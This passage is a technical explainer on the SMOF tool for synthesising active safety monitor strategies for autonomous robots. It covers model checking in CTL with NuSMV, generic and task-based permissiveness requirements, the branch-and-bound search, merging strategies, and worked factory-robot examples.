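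Suppose that whenever the robot visits a state infinitely often, it also takes each available step from that state infinitely often. Under this fairness assumption, AG(EF(*deliver*)) implies, in a finite model, that deliveries keep happening and not just that they remain possible. An endless run through finitely many states must visit at least one of them infinitely often. The robot then also visits that state's successors infinitely often, then their successors, and so on to every reachable state, including one where it delivers. But fairness is an assumption about the controller and the surroundings, and it fails for the robot whose navigation software never makes it reverse.

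### When the model contains impossible steps

The formula's second limit is that an overlooked link between two variables in the model can make a strategy look more permissive than it is, although the safety result still holds. The overlooked link leaves extra transitions in the model, which *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* calls a "super-graph" of the true one.

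The difference arises because AG(not *cata*) is a condition on all paths, while EF(*s*) requires only one path, which may exist only in the super-graph.

The prohibited zone is a small example. In the 2018 version of the model, any step that ends with the robot at rest leaves its distance to the zone unchanged. Suppose an engineer writes only half of this constraint, that such a step never brings the robot closer. The strategy is still to stop the robot when it gets close.

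| | Full constraint | Half of the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Next states from "close, at rest" | close, at rest | close, at rest; or far, at rest |
| AG(not *cata*) | true | true |
| AG(EF(*moving*)) | false | true |

With half of the constraint, the stationary robot in the model can drift away from the zone, and the monitor then releases it. The model checker correctly reports that the strategy is safe. It also reports that the robot can always move again, although the real robot will stay beside the zone until someone fetches it.

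A model with too many transitions can also make universal permissiveness fail when it holds for the real robot, because the property combines the two quantifiers. Suppose a high kerb always stops the real robot well before it gets close to the zone, but the engineers left the kerb out of the model. The modelled robot can then get stuck beside the zone, so AG(EF(*moving*)) fails, although the real robot never gets into that position. Neither a positive nor a negative verdict on universal permissiveness from such a model is therefore reliable. A negative verdict on simple permissiveness is still reliable, because if the model contains no path to a state, the real robot has none either.

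The Toulouse team built a partial remedy into its early formulas. The 2014 paper uses the term "diagonal transition" for a step in which two independent variables change class at once, for example when the speed rises just as the arm extends. Such transitions are possible but very unlikely. The safety test includes them because they could still cause an accident, but the permissiveness tests exclude them because a robot should not have to rely on a coincidence to get back to work.

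To exclude diagonal transitions, the model carries a flag, mem(*diag*), which starts false and becomes permanently true after the first one. Simple permissiveness becomes EF(*s* and not mem(*diag*)), so only paths without a diagonal transition count. Universal permissiveness becomes AG(not mem(*diag*) → EF(*s* and not mem(*diag*))). This makes both tests deliberately pessimistic. The flag removes only steps that the engineers have classed as unlikely, so it does not account for a dependency they have overlooked, such as the other half of the constraint in the example, where only one variable changes. Masson's later definitions leave the flag out.

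### Whether one definition can suit every robot

*Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* concludes that no generic definition gives the best trade-off for every system, and that the requirement has to include information about the application. It bases this on two cases, the speed limit and the runway lights, because the robot can do without the warning state only in the first.

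Two examples are enough to establish this general claim. In simplified form, both robots have the same model: a safe state, a warning state and a catastrophic state in a row, with the same transitions between them. A monitor that keeps the robot out of the warning state is harmless to the first robot but prevents the second from completing its mission. Any definition that uses only the states, their labels and the transitions must classify both monitors the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

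The generic definition can still be useful, and it causes problems only when a strategy fails it. A strategy that satisfies universal permissiveness also satisfies every requirement that a particular set of non-catastrophic states stay reachable, so the engineers don't need to model the robot's tasks.

It is hard to judge from the published cases how often this happens. LAAS-CNRS calls generic permissiveness "very demanding" and says that the difficulty of maintaining it is often why the tool finds no solution. Masson discusses six invariants from two robots, and SMOF found a satisfactory strategy at the first attempt for only two of them. For three of the other four, there was a safe strategy but none that was also permissive. But *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* tried task-based requirements on the factory robot's seven monitorable invariants and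 found different results for only three. These samples are small and come from a single laboratory, and Masson took two of her six invariants from an earlier project to illustrate SMOF's limitations.

The numbers fit the way SMOF already works, with universal permissiveness as the default and a more specific requirement for cases in which it fails. One reason not to start with a task-based requirement is that it protects only the tasks someone wrote down, while universal permissiveness also protects tasks that nobody thought of.

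## How the synthesis algorithm finds a strategy

The safety and permissiveness formulas can only test an existing strategy. The speed-limit example had only two candidate strategies, which an engineer could check by hand. Larger models have far too many for that, so SMOF includes a synthesis program that generates candidates and calls the model checker NuSMV to test them.

### Counting the candidates

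In the model for one safety invariant, let *W* be the set of warning states and *I* the set of available interventions. A strategy is a function *N* that assigns a subset of *I* to each warning state. The monitor applies the interventions in *N*(*s*) whenever the robot is in warning state *s*. If *N*(*s*) is empty, the monitor does nothing, and if it has several members, the monitor applies them together.

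A set of *i* interventions has 2^*i* subsets. The choice is free in each of the *w* warning states, so the number of candidate strategies is

`(2^i)^w = 2^(i·w)`

| Model | Warning states | Interventions | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Factory robot: arm and speed | 3 | 2 | 64 |
| Factory robot: box on the base | 5 | 3 | 32,768 |
| Runway robot: one obstacle | 16 | 2 | about 4.3 billion |

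With two interventions, every additional warning state multiplies the number of candidates by four.

### Adding one rule at a time

The team's early tool had an interactive mode that let an engineer build a single strategy with the model checker's help. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* demonstrates this mode on the factory robot's arm, which must be folded when the robot drives fast. The monitor can apply the brakes or lock the arm.

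1. NuSMV finds a path to the catastrophic state. Just before the end of this path, the speed is in the margin and the arm is extended. Only braking can help, because the lock requires a folded arm.
2. NuSMV finds another path, through the state in which the speed is in the margin and the arm is folded. Both interventions would work, and the engineer chooses the lock because it costs no permissiveness.
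3. A third path leads through the state in which the speed is above the limit and the arm is folded. The engineer chooses the lock again.
4. NuSMV finds no more paths to the catastrophic state, so the three rules form a safe strategy.

To find interventions to suggest, the tool starts the model in the warning state and checks the formula *i* → (*precondition* and AX(not *cata*)) for each intervention *i*. AX(*p*) means that *p* holds in every possible next state. An intervention qualifies if its precondition is true and it removes every direct step to catastrophe.

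After each choice, the model checker tests permissiveness again. If the test fails, the engineer can accept the loss, try another intervention or intervene earlier on the path. Intervening earlier usually reduces permissiveness more, because the robot may no longer reach the states further along.

The formula for suggestions checks only one step ahead, so it can produce an intervention that causes problems elsewhere. In step 2, braking also qualifies, but universal permissiveness would be lost because the robot could then never exceed the limit with its arm folded. An engineer who chose braking would have to notice this and go back. The automatic search explores such alternatives systematically.

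### The search tree

The automatic search is a branch-and-bound algorithm. It builds each strategy step by step and abandons a partial strategy once a test shows that no completion of it would be worthwhile. Masson and colleagues draw the search as a tree in which each level corresponds to a warning state and the branches at that level are the possible combinations of interventions. Each path from the root to a leaf is one strategy.

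The following invented example is small enough to search by hand. A vehicle must not move with its door open. Its speed is either *stopped* or *moving*, its door is either *closed* or *open*, and the two never change in the same step.

| State | Type | Possible next states without a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped, closed | safe, initial | same state; stopped, open; moving, closed |
| Stopped, open | warning | same state; stopped, closed; moving, open |
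| Moving, closed | warning | same state; stopped, closed; moving, open |
| Moving, open | catastrophic | same state |

The monitor can hold the drive, which keeps a stopped vehicle from setting off, or lock the door, which keeps a closed door closed. Neither intervention has any other effect. With two warning states and two interventions, there are 4² = 16 candidates:

| When stopped with the door open ↓ / when moving with the door closed → | Nothing | Hold the drive | Lock the door | Both |
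|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| **Hold the drive** | unsafe | unsafe | safe, minimal | safe |
| **Lock the door** | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| **Both** | unsafe | unsafe | safe | safe |

Four of the 16 candidates are safe. All four allow the same transitions, since holding the drive has no effect on a moving vehicle and locking has no effect on an open door. They are also universally permissive. The vehicle can close its door while its drive is held and stop while its door is locked, so it can reach any of the three non-catastrophic states from any other.

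Masson calls a strategy minimal if removing any single intervention from it would violate the invariant. Only one of the four safe strategies is minimal. It holds the drive when the door is open and locks the door when the vehicle is moving.

A program could find this strategy in the tree as follows:

1. It first chooses interventions for the state *stopped, open*. Doing nothing leaves the step to *moving, open*, and so does locking the door. No choice for the other warning state can remove that step, so the program drops both branches and the eight strategies they contain.
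2. Holding the drive removes the step, so the program keeps this branch.
3. Applying both interventions also removes the step, but the lock is superfluous. A program that only wants minimal strategies drops this branch, which contains four more.
4. Under "hold the drive", the program turns to the state *moving, closed*. Doing nothing or holding the drive leaves a step to the catastrophic state. Locking the door removes it.
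5. The model checker tests the complete strategy against AG(not *cata*) and against AG(EF(*s*)) for each of the three non-catastrophic states. All four formulas hold.

SMOF also tests validity, meaning that the monitor never applies an intervention whose precondition is false. If the lock had the precondition "door closed" and the hold had the precondition "vehicle stopped", only the minimal one of the four safe strategies would be valid. The tool's installation guide, *Download* (Machin, Dufossé and Masson, 2015), lists separate NuSMV scripts for safety, validity and permissiveness.

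### Which branches a program can drop

According to LAAS-CNRS, the search calls NuSMV to check its criteria for cutting branches and to confirm finished solutions. A cut is sound if it never discards a strategy the engineer wants. The structure of the model determines which cuts are sound.

Dropping a branch when EF(*s*) fails is sound if the program tests a partial strategy by leaving the undecided warning states without interventions, and if no intervention has a sequential precondition. Under these conditions, the program can only add interventions further down the tree, and interventions only remove transitions, so if the robot has already lost its last path to a required state, no later choice can restore it.

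For universal permissiveness, the program can drop a branch once some non-catastrophic state no longer has a path to another. The generic requirement includes a path from each of these states to every other, so every strategy further down the branch will fail too. Dropping every branch that fails AG(EF(*s*)) would remove almost everything at the start, because a half-built strategy usually still lets the robot reach a catastrophic state and so fails the formula.

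Step 1 of the door example used another cut, which drops a branch if the interventions chosen for a warning state leave a direct step to catastrophe. The cut is sound under generic permissiveness, because the robot must remain able to reach that warning state and would be one step from an accident there. Without this requirement, the cut can discard safe strategies. For example, the factory robot's brake-only strategy needs no rule for the state above the speed limit, because the robot never reaches that state, but the cut would reject the strategy for lacking one.

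Dropping superfluous interventions, as in step 3, discards some safe strategies, so it is sound only if the engineer wants just the minimal ones.

Sequential preconditions are a more serious difficulty because they can make an intervention's effectiveness in one state depend on the rule for another. In Masson's model of the factory robot, the brake is effective only if the monitor triggers it just as the speed enters the margin. Suppose the program first assigns the brake to the state where the speed is in the margin and the arm is extended, and leaves the folded-arm states undecided. The robot's speed can then enter the margin while the arm is folded, and the arm can extend a step later. The monitor brakes only then, which is too late, so the partial strategy is unsafe.

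But the branch becomes safe if the monitor locks the arm in both folded-arm warning states. The robot can then be in the margin with its arm extended only if the arm was already extended when the robot entered, and in that case the monitor brakes in time. SMOF finds this strategy for the full set of interventions, whereas a program that discarded the branch as soon as it appeared unsafe would miss this strategy.

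### Three variants and what an empty result proves

SMOF's search has three variants, which differ in how many cutting criteria they use. Masson describes what each one returns:

| Variant | Strategies returned | What it proves if it returns none |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | All satisfactory strategies; an optional extra step keeps only the minimal ones | The model has no satisfactory strategy |
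| Superset | All minimal strategies and some others | The model has no satisfactory strategy |
| Fast | Some of the minimal strategies | Nothing |

The superset variant is conclusive even though it skips many strategies. The reason is easiest to see without sequential preconditions. Removing interventions one at a time from any safe and universally permissive strategy, for as long as it stays safe, produces a minimal strategy. This strategy is still permissive, because removing interventions only restores transitions between non-catastrophic states and keeps every existing path. So if any satisfactory strategy exists, a minimal one does too, and the superset variant would return it.

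The fast variant explores a smaller tree, and Masson reports that it is very efficient in most cases. However, it may cut every satisfactory strategy, especially when interventions have sequential preconditions, as with the brake and the arm lock. One runway-robot model had 94 warning states, too many for the superset variant to search in a realistic time. The fast variant finished in four minutes but found no strategy, although NuSMV later confirmed one that Masson had encoded by hand.

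Even when the algorithm proves that no strategy exists, that result applies only to the model, the interventions in it and the chosen permissiveness requirement. Changing any of these can produce a solution.

Having too many solutions can also be a problem. For the factory robot's box, *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* reports 32 strategies, which the team considered too many. One only brakes, and the other 31 combine braking with various gripper locks. Keeping only the minimal strategies would reduce the list to one.

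For the arm, the same paper reports three strategies. They are identical in the margin and differ only when the robot is above the speed limit with its arm folded, where the monitor can lock the arm, brake or do both. Locking alone and braking alone are both minimal, so the tool also counts the states in which the monitor intervenes, the combined interventions and the states in which the robot cannot remain. The team chose locking alone because it leaves only one state in which the robot cannot remain, while the other two strategies leave two. The paper concedes that this comparison always favours locks over actions such as braking, and that engineers may prefer an action when they build the machine.

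### A door that freezes

Suppose the vehicle's designers can still lock the door but cannot hold the drive separately. Instead, they have a "freeze", which keeps both the speed and the door as they are.

When the vehicle has stopped with its door open, the monitor now has to freeze it, because the lock has no effect on an open door. When the vehicle is moving with its door closed, the lock, the freeze, or both together prevent the accident. Six of the 16 candidates are therefore safe.

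Like the full stop beside the prohibited zone, all six satisfy simple permissiveness but not universal permissiveness. The vehicle starts with its door closed and can either open it or set off, but once it has stopped with its door open, the freeze is permanent.

With the default requirement, the exhaustive variant would return no strategies. This would prove that the freeze and the lock cannot provide universal permissiveness, but not that the vehicle cannot be protected. With simple permissiveness, the same search would return all six strategies.

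Two of these strategies are minimal, and both freeze the vehicle when its door is open. When the vehicle is moving, one strategy locks the door and the other freezes the vehicle, which can then never stop. The tool would present both as safe, simply permissive and minimal. An engineer still has to read the strategies before choosing one, particularly after weakening the permissiveness requirement.

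### Combining strategies for several invariants

SMOF searches for a strategy for each invariant separately, which greatly reduces the number of candidates. The factory robot's arm model has 64 candidate strategies and its box model has 32,768, for a total of 32,832. Testing every pair would involve about 2.1 million combinations. But strategies found separately may conflict when the same monitor applies both, so the engineers merge the models with their chosen strategies and test the result.

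The models may divide the same quantity differently. On Masson's runway robot, the speed-limit model has three speed classes, while the collision model only distinguishes a stationary robot from a moving one. The merged model uses the thresholds of both:

| Merged class | Speed | Class in the speed-limit model | Class in the collision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standstill | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Moving, below the margin | 0 | 1 |
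| 2 | In the margin | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | At or above the maximum | 2 | 1 |

Engineers also have to add any dependencies between variables from different models. An intervention becomes active in the merged model if at least one strategy calls for it. It affects every model that contains it, if its preconditions hold there. For example, if the collision strategy stops the robot, the robot also stops in the model for prohibited zones.

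The merged model can reveal three kinds of problem.

Two strategies have contradictory effects when no next state can satisfy both, for example if one requires the speed to rise and the other requires it to fall. A basic NuSMV command detects this. The safety test alone might not reveal the conflict, because a model with no next state cannot reach a catastrophic state.

**Conflicts outside the model.** Suppose one rule cuts the power to all motors while another relies on a motor to hold up a heavy arm. If the model has no variable for power, this conflict does not appear in it. Masson therefore requires the engineers to identify and list the pairs of interventions themselves that the monitor must never apply together. For each pair *i* and *j*, the model checker tests AG(not (*i* and *j*)).

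Two strategies can each be permissive and still trap the robot when combined. Suppose one blocks forward motion near an obstacle in front, and the other blocks reversing near an obstacle behind. Either one alone leaves the robot a way out, but if the robot stops at a wall and someone puts a pallet down behind it, the two together leave it unable to move. SMOF therefore repeats the permissiveness test on the merged model.

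Some apparent conflicts disappear once the engineers add information about the thresholds. When the Toulouse team merged the arm and box strategies, NuSMV reported that every pair of interventions could occur together. The arm strategy brakes just below its speed limit V₀, while the box strategy intervenes only from V₁ − *m* upwards, where V₁ is the limit for carrying a box and *m* is the margin. After the team specified that V₀ is less than V₁ − *m*, the arm strategy's braking no longer coincided with any of the box strategy's interventions. Masson found no conflicts among the strategies for the runway robot's four invariants.

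The merged test checks only the strategies the engineers selected. If it fails, another pair of strategies from the separate searches may still be compatible, so it is worth keeping more than one solution for each invariant.

### The SMOF tool today

LAAS-CNRS distributes SMOF as free software with source code. Machin and Dufossé released an earlier version in *Safety rule synthesis* (2014), and the current package dates from 2015. The team has applied the method to the factory robot, the runway robot and an agricultural robot that feeds livestock. *Model-checking and Game Theory for the Synthesis of Safety Rules* describes another version the team built, which treats synthesis as a game between the monitor and an adversary. The team dropped that version because of its performance.

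To use the tool, an engineer writes the model in one file and lists the interventions and variables in another. An initialisation program identifies the catastrophic and warning states and generates the permissiveness formulas. The synthesis program then searches for strategies. By default, it uses up to 15 parallel threads and returns only minimal strategies.

The engineer can also edit the generated file to weaken universal permissiveness to simple permissiveness for an individual state, or to remove the requirement for that state. But Machin and colleagues warn that rerunning the initialisation program erases these edits. The engineer has to rerun it after every change to the model, because a new constraint can change which states are warning states.

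SMOF remains a research prototype. The developers tested it with NuSMV 2.5.4 on a 2014 release of Xubuntu Linux, and intervention names cannot exceed ten characters. The newest work on the project's own list, LAAS-CNRS's *Publications* (2024), is Masson's 2019 thesis.

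## Stating permissiveness in terms of the system's tasks

SMOF's search can fail to find a solution because its default, generic permissiveness requirement protects states that the robot never needs. In *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems*, Masson, Guiochet, Waeselynck, Cabrera, Cassel and Törngren propose custom permissiveness, which protects only the states that matter for the robot's tasks.

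Engineers describe each task by a predicate, *req*, over observable variables, such as "the speed is at least 1 m/s". The requirement is AG(EF(*req*)), which means that from every state the robot can reach, it has a path to a state where *req* holds. The formula has the same form as universal permissiveness, but *req* can cover many states. A strategy may make some of those states unreachable as long as the robot always has a path to at least one, and states that satisfy no *req* don't themselves have to stay reachable.

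### From a task to a predicate

A task (the paper says "functionality") is a goal that the designers built the system to achieve, such as "move from A to B" or "pick up an object". For each safety invariant, the engineers select the tasks that involve the variables in its model. An invariant that concerns only the position of an arm, for example, needs no requirement about driving. The interventions are also worth checking, because a monitor that protects the arm by cutting power to the whole robot also stops it from driving, even though the model has no speed variable.

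The engineers then divide each variable into the classes that matter for the task. If the robot must cruise at a speed V, within a tolerance δ, the task variable `v_f` has three classes: 0 for speeds below V − δ, 1 for speeds within the tolerance and 2 for speeds above V + δ. The predicate is `v_f=1`, and the robot need not be able to reach class 2. One task can have several predicates. "Move", for instance, might need one for cruising and another for slow motion.

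The safety model also divides speed into ranges, but it does so at the limit and at the start of the margin. These values need not match either end of the cruising range.

### Binding the task model to the safety model

The combined model has two variables for the same physical speed, `v_inv` in the safety model and `v_f` in the task model. Unless the engineers link them, NuSMV treats them as independent. It could find a path on which `v_f` rises to cruising speed while `v_inv` stays at standstill, so a robot with locked brakes would pass the test.

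The link is a third variable, called a "glue" variable, with classes fine enough to determine the values of the other two. In the 2018 paper's example, the safety model distinguishes three speeds and the task model two:

| `v_glue` | Speed | `v_inv` | `v_f` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stationary or slow | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Medium | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | High | 2 | 1 |

Each row becomes one line of code:

`INVAR v_glue=0 ↔ v_inv=0 & v_f=0;`

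`INVAR v_glue=1 ↔ v_inv=1 & v_f=1;`

`INVAR v_glue=2 ↔ v_inv=2 & v_f=1;`

`INVAR` introduces a condition that must hold in every state, and `↔` means "exactly when". The two original variables have 3 × 2 = 6 combinations, and these lines allow only three of them. If locked brakes keep `v_inv` at 0, `v_f` must now stay at 0 too, so AG(EF(`v_f=1`)) fails, as it should.

The glue variable needs only three values here because the task's only threshold, between slow and medium, is also a threshold of the safety model. However, if "high" is the forbidden class and "medium" is its margin, the robot can satisfy `v_f=1` safely only inside the margin, so the task requirement is no easier to meet than the generic one. In her thesis, Masson instead puts the task's threshold between standstill and motion. This splits the lowest safety class in two, so the glue variable needs the same four values as the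 runway robot's merged speed variable: standstill, moving below the margin, in the margin, and at or above the maximum.

The predicate for "move" is now true for every value except standstill. A monitor that never lets the speed enter the margin passes because the robot can still move at lower speeds, although the same monitor fails under universal permissiveness. A monitor that locks the brakes permanently fails because it keeps the robot at standstill. Both results are right for a robot that cruises below the margin.

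If the two models contain different but related quantities, such as speed and acceleration, engineers link these quantities with a dependency constraint, as they do within a safety model.

A glue variable depends on the engineers knowing the order of the thresholds. If they place the cruising speed below the margin when it is actually inside the margin, the model checker may accept a monitor that stops the robot from ever cruising.

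### Why the change can only add strategies

Suppose that a strategy satisfies the generic requirement, and that *req* is true in at least one non-catastrophic state *t*.

1. By the generic requirement, AG(EF(*t*)) holds, so the robot has a path to *t* from every state it can reach.
2. Since *req* is true in *t*, each of these paths also leads to a state in which *req* holds.
3. Therefore AG(EF(*req*)) holds.

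The same argument works for every predicate on the list, and the safety test has not changed, so every strategy that was acceptable before is still acceptable. Some strategies that were unacceptable before are now acceptable too, because the robot can satisfy *req* in some other state after losing *t*. For the factory robot, for example, the new requirement admits a second strategy, which uses only the brakes.

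One of the proof's two conditions is that *req* must be true in some non-catastrophic state that the unmonitored robot can reach. If an engineer specifies a cruising speed above the safety limit, no safe strategy can satisfy the requirement.

The other condition is that both requirements apply to the same model, including the task variables. Adding variables can change whether a requirement holds. Suppose the first model of a prohibited zone contains only the robot's distance from it, and the intervention prevents the robot from getting any closer. In this model the robot can still back away, so the generic requirement holds. If the engineers then add a speed variable and specify that the intervention works by holding the robot still, the robot can no longer back away and AG(EF(*move*)) fails, which the first model was too coarse to show.

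Unlike universal permissiveness, a task requirement does not always imply safety. In the four-value model, a robot that has exceeded its maximum speed still counts as moving, so AG(EF(*move*)) holds even without a monitor. A task requirement therefore cannot replace the safety test, but this is not a problem in SMOF, which tests safety separately.

### Relaxing a task requirement

Sometimes no safe strategy satisfies all the task requirements either. The engineers can then relax the requirement for one task and keep the others at full strength. The 2018 paper offers three ways to do this:

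| Change | New requirement | Work for the engineer | What the robot may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge *req* to *req′* | AG(EF(*req′*)) | Redraw the task's classes and the binding | The more demanding form of the task, such as full cruising speed |
| Require only simple permissiveness | EF(*req*) | Change one number in a file | The task itself, permanently, after an intervention |
| Delete the requirement | None | Change one number in a file | The task itself, from the start |

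To enlarge *req*, the engineers must choose a *req′* that is true wherever *req* is true. For example, "at least 0.5 m/s" is a valid enlargement of "at least 1 m/s", but a narrow band around 0.5 m/s does not enlarge a narrow band around 1 m/s, because neither contains the other. The proof that no strategy is lost would not apply in that case. Enlarging compromises the robot's task the least, since the robot can still do the job, perhaps with more time or effort. But it takes the most modelling work, because the engineers have to know how the new threshold compares with those in the safety model.

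For the 2018 experiments, the team entered the formulas by hand and altered a script that SMOF had generated. By the time of Masson's thesis, the tool generated the formulas automatically. The engineer writes only the predicates and gives each task a restriction level in a configuration file: 0 for universal permissiveness, 1 for simple permissiveness and 2 for no requirement. This makes it very easy to choose the relaxations that can leave the robot unable to do a task at all.

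Simple permissiveness for driving allows an emergency stop to leave the robot unable to drive until an operator resets it. The stricter requirement still applies to handling objects.

The 2018 paper describes the relaxed task as fully available until the monitor intervenes. This is true in its prohibited-zone example, but EF(*req*) by itself guarantees only that at least one path from the initial state leads to a state where *req* holds. If *req* already holds in the initial state, EF(*req*) guarantees nothing. A robot that starts at rest satisfies EF(*stop*) under every strategy, so relaxing "stop" to simple permissiveness has the same effect as deleting it. The same is true of "fold the arm" if the arm starts folded.

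Engineers can still learn from deleting a requirement. If they find a strategy only after deleting "handle objects while moving", they know that this task is incompatible with the required safety, given the present interventions. They can then revisit the hazard analysis and change the robot's design or operating rules.

The method does not rank the tasks, so the engineers have to decide which one to relax. Masson suggests adding priorities, so that the tool could give up the least important tasks first.

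### What the template cannot express

Separate requirements do not guarantee that the robot can do two things at once. Suppose the list contains "drive at cruising speed" and "extend the arm". A monitor that keeps the arm folded whenever the robot is cruising satisfies both, because the robot can slow down, extend its arm, fold it and speed up. If the work involves cruising with the arm extended, the engineers have to notice this and add a third predicate that combines the two conditions, which the template allows.

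A harder problem is that *req* describes a single state, while many tasks are sequences of events. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) identifies 22 recurring patterns in 245 mission descriptions from the robotics literature, including visiting places in order, patrolling and reacting to events. One of its examples is a robot that has to visit the kitchen and then the office.

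If the template's requirements AG(EF(*kitchen*)) and AG(EF(*office*)) both hold, the robot can reach the kitchen from anywhere, then reach the office from there, and repeat this indefinitely. Together, the two requirements therefore ensure that it can visit the places in a given order or patrol them forever. This no longer follows if the engineers relax either requirement to simple permissiveness.

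The template cannot control what happens on the way to a goal. Menghi and colleagues point out that "kitchen, then office" often also means that the robot must not enter the office before it has been to the kitchen. In CTL, E[*p* U *q*] means that on some path *p* holds until *q* does, so this stricter order is possible if E[not *office* U *kitchen*] holds at the start. If the monitor blocks every route to the kitchen except the one through the office, this formula fails, but both AG(EF) requirements can still hold.

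Transport has the same problem. A monitor could make a robot put down its box whenever the robot sets off. The robot can still move, and it can still hold a box at the destination if there are boxes there to pick up, so both predicates stay reachable. But it can never carry a box from one place to another. To rule out this monitor, the engineers would have to require that E[*holding* U (*holding* and *at destination*)] is true whenever the robot holds a box.

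The template also has no deadlines or frequencies, so a monitor that stops the robot fifty times a day can pass the same test as one that stops it once a year. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to visit the kitchen every hour. SMOF cannot express this because the steps in its models have no fixed duration. Signal temporal logic, which the paper also describes, attaches time intervals to its operators, so it can state that something happens within 60 minutes. Using it in SMOF would take much more than a new formula, because the models would need timed steps and, as the paper notes, verification and synthesis are generally undecidable for this logic, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

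### Forgotten tasks

A task missing from the list has no formula, so the tool doesn't reject a strategy for making that task impossible. With an empty list, every safe strategy is acceptable, including one that locks the brakes. If the engineers of the runway robot listed "drive" and "stop" but forgot "measure a light", they could end up with a monitor that keeps the robot away from the lights, which generic permissiveness would have ruled out.

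One precaution is to check the chosen strategy against the generic formulas anyway and report any failures without rejecting the strategy. Masson's diagnosis tool lists the permissiveness formulas that a strategy fails. For each state in those formulas, the engineers could ask whether some task needs it. This is practical for a model with six states, but much less so for one with hundreds.

Masson leaves open how engineers should identify the right tasks. She suggests starting from model-based descriptions of the system, as HAZOP-UML does for hazards. The use case diagrams from the hazard analysis would be a natural source, since they already show what people do with the robot.

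### Whether the template is enough

*Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* acknowledges that some tasks may need another kind of formula. It does not yet consider such tasks, and says that the template has been sufficient for those considered so far. This is weak evidence, because the team that designed the template also chose the tasks, which were mostly simple ones such as moving, stopping and extending an arm. The paper's robot is meant to pick up and transport objects, but the requirements for the arm and speed do not specify that an object stays in the gripper on the way.

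A better argument for the template is that most of the patterns Menghi and colleagues collected describe what a robot should do, which is the controller's responsibility. The monitor only has to leave it possible, and AG(EF(*req*)) keeps many sequences possible as well as single states. The template therefore seems adequate for tasks that consist of reaching certain positions or speeds. It is inadequate when a condition has to hold throughout, as in transport, or when time matters.

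The first of these gaps looks easy to close, since Masson says that the synthesis could handle any type of CTL property, including the transport formula, with minor changes to the tool. But engineers would then have to write such formulas correctly, and the template exists partly so that they don't have to. Menghi and colleagues address this difficulty with a tool that turns structured English sentences into formulas of CTL and linear temporal logic (LTL). Their patterns could express 1,154 of the 1,251 existing mission specifications they examined, but only 22 of the 1,251 were in CTL. The rest were in LTL, which cannot express permissiveness, so a library of ready-made permissiveness formulas would need a good deal of new work.

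### Learning tasks from examples

Researchers have also tried to infer specifications instead of writing them by hand. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) learn a robot's task from demonstrations. In their main example, an underwater vehicle must visit a shipwreck and a school of fish, in either order, while avoiding coral reefs. The method represents the task as a probabilistic automaton, a small state machine that tracks what the robot has done so far and assigns each possible next event a probability that reflects the demonstrators' preferences.

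The automaton can express sequences, which a single *req* cannot. Watanabe and colleagues also enforce given safety constraints throughout learning, and report that in their experiments the learned automata never included unsafe behaviour. They then compute a strategy that completes the task whatever the environment does.

Sensor faults and missing data can make recorded demonstrations inaccurate. To allow for this, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, group each recorded trace with similar ones and look for the smallest LTL formula that fits at least one trace in every group. In their evaluation, the learned formulas were closer to the true ones than those from existing methods.

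Demonstrations could help engineers list the robot's tasks, since any state that the robot regularly visits at work is a candidate for *req*. But they show only what the robot did while someone was recording. A rare task, such as retreating from a blocked corridor, may not appear, so the engineers would still have to look for tasks missing from the list.

SMOF's requirements are written in CTL, a branching-time logic. *Learning Branching-Time Properties in CTL and ATL via Constraint Solving* (2024) notes that learning has received considerably less attention for such logics than for linear-time ones. In *Inferring Properties in Computation Tree Logic*, Roy and Neider (2023) infer CTL formulas from a finite model of a system. They explain that fitting the model is not enough to make a formula useful, because the trivial formula *true* holds in every model. Their method therefore looks for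 a short formula that holds in as few other models as possible. For a robot, this would yield a concise description of what it can physically do, but would not show which of these abilities its work requires.

Roy and Neider also solve a version of the problem that seems closer to what a monitor's designers need. Their algorithm takes some desirable models and some undesirable ones, and finds the smallest CTL formula that is true of every desirable model and no undesirable one. Engineers could label a few monitored robots as acceptable or unacceptable and use the algorithm to generate the requirement.

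The formula the algorithm finds would depend heavily on the choice of examples. If the acceptable example is the cart with limited acceleration and the unacceptable one is the cart with locked brakes, EX(*moving*), which means that the cart can be moving at the next step, already distinguishes them. The algorithm would choose this formula over AG(EF(*moving*)) because it is shorter, but EX(*moving*) would also accept a monitor that lets the cart set off once and then stops it permanently. To obtain the stronger requirement, the engineers would have to include such a monitor among the unacceptable examples, so they would already have to know what could go wrong.

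## A factory robot: strategies under general and task-based requirements

The Toulouse team compared the two kinds of permissiveness on the factory robot from the earlier examples. Masson and colleagues identify it as a KUKA OmniRob, a mobile platform with a jointed arm on top. It works among people, picks up boxes of parts from shelves and work stations, and can carry them on its base. The hazard analysis produced 100 deviations with a severity above zero and led to 13 safety invariants, seven of which a monitor could handle.

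*Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* defines task requirements for its models of all seven invariants and compares the results with those for generic permissiveness. The results differed for three of them, which concern the extended arm, a tilted box and a prohibited zone. Each synthesis for these three took less than half a second on a laptop processor, but the models are tiny, so these times don't show how the tool would perform on larger ones.

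### The arm and the speed limit

The arm must be folded or the speed must be below a limit. The names used here for the model's six states combine the arm position (F for folded, E for extended) with the speed class (0 below the margin, 1 in it, 2 at or above the limit). E2 is the catastrophic state, and F1, F2 and E1 are the warning states.

The monitor can lock a folded arm in place, or brake as the speed enters the margin.

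The team took four task requirements from the robot's specifications:

- **Cruise motion:** AG(EF(*speed at or above the minimum cruising speed*)), because the robot has to carry objects around the workshop.
- **Slow motion:** AG(EF(*speed below the minimum cruising speed*)), because it also has to stop or move slowly.
- **Arm extension:** AG(EF(*arm extended*)), because it handles objects beyond the edge of its base.
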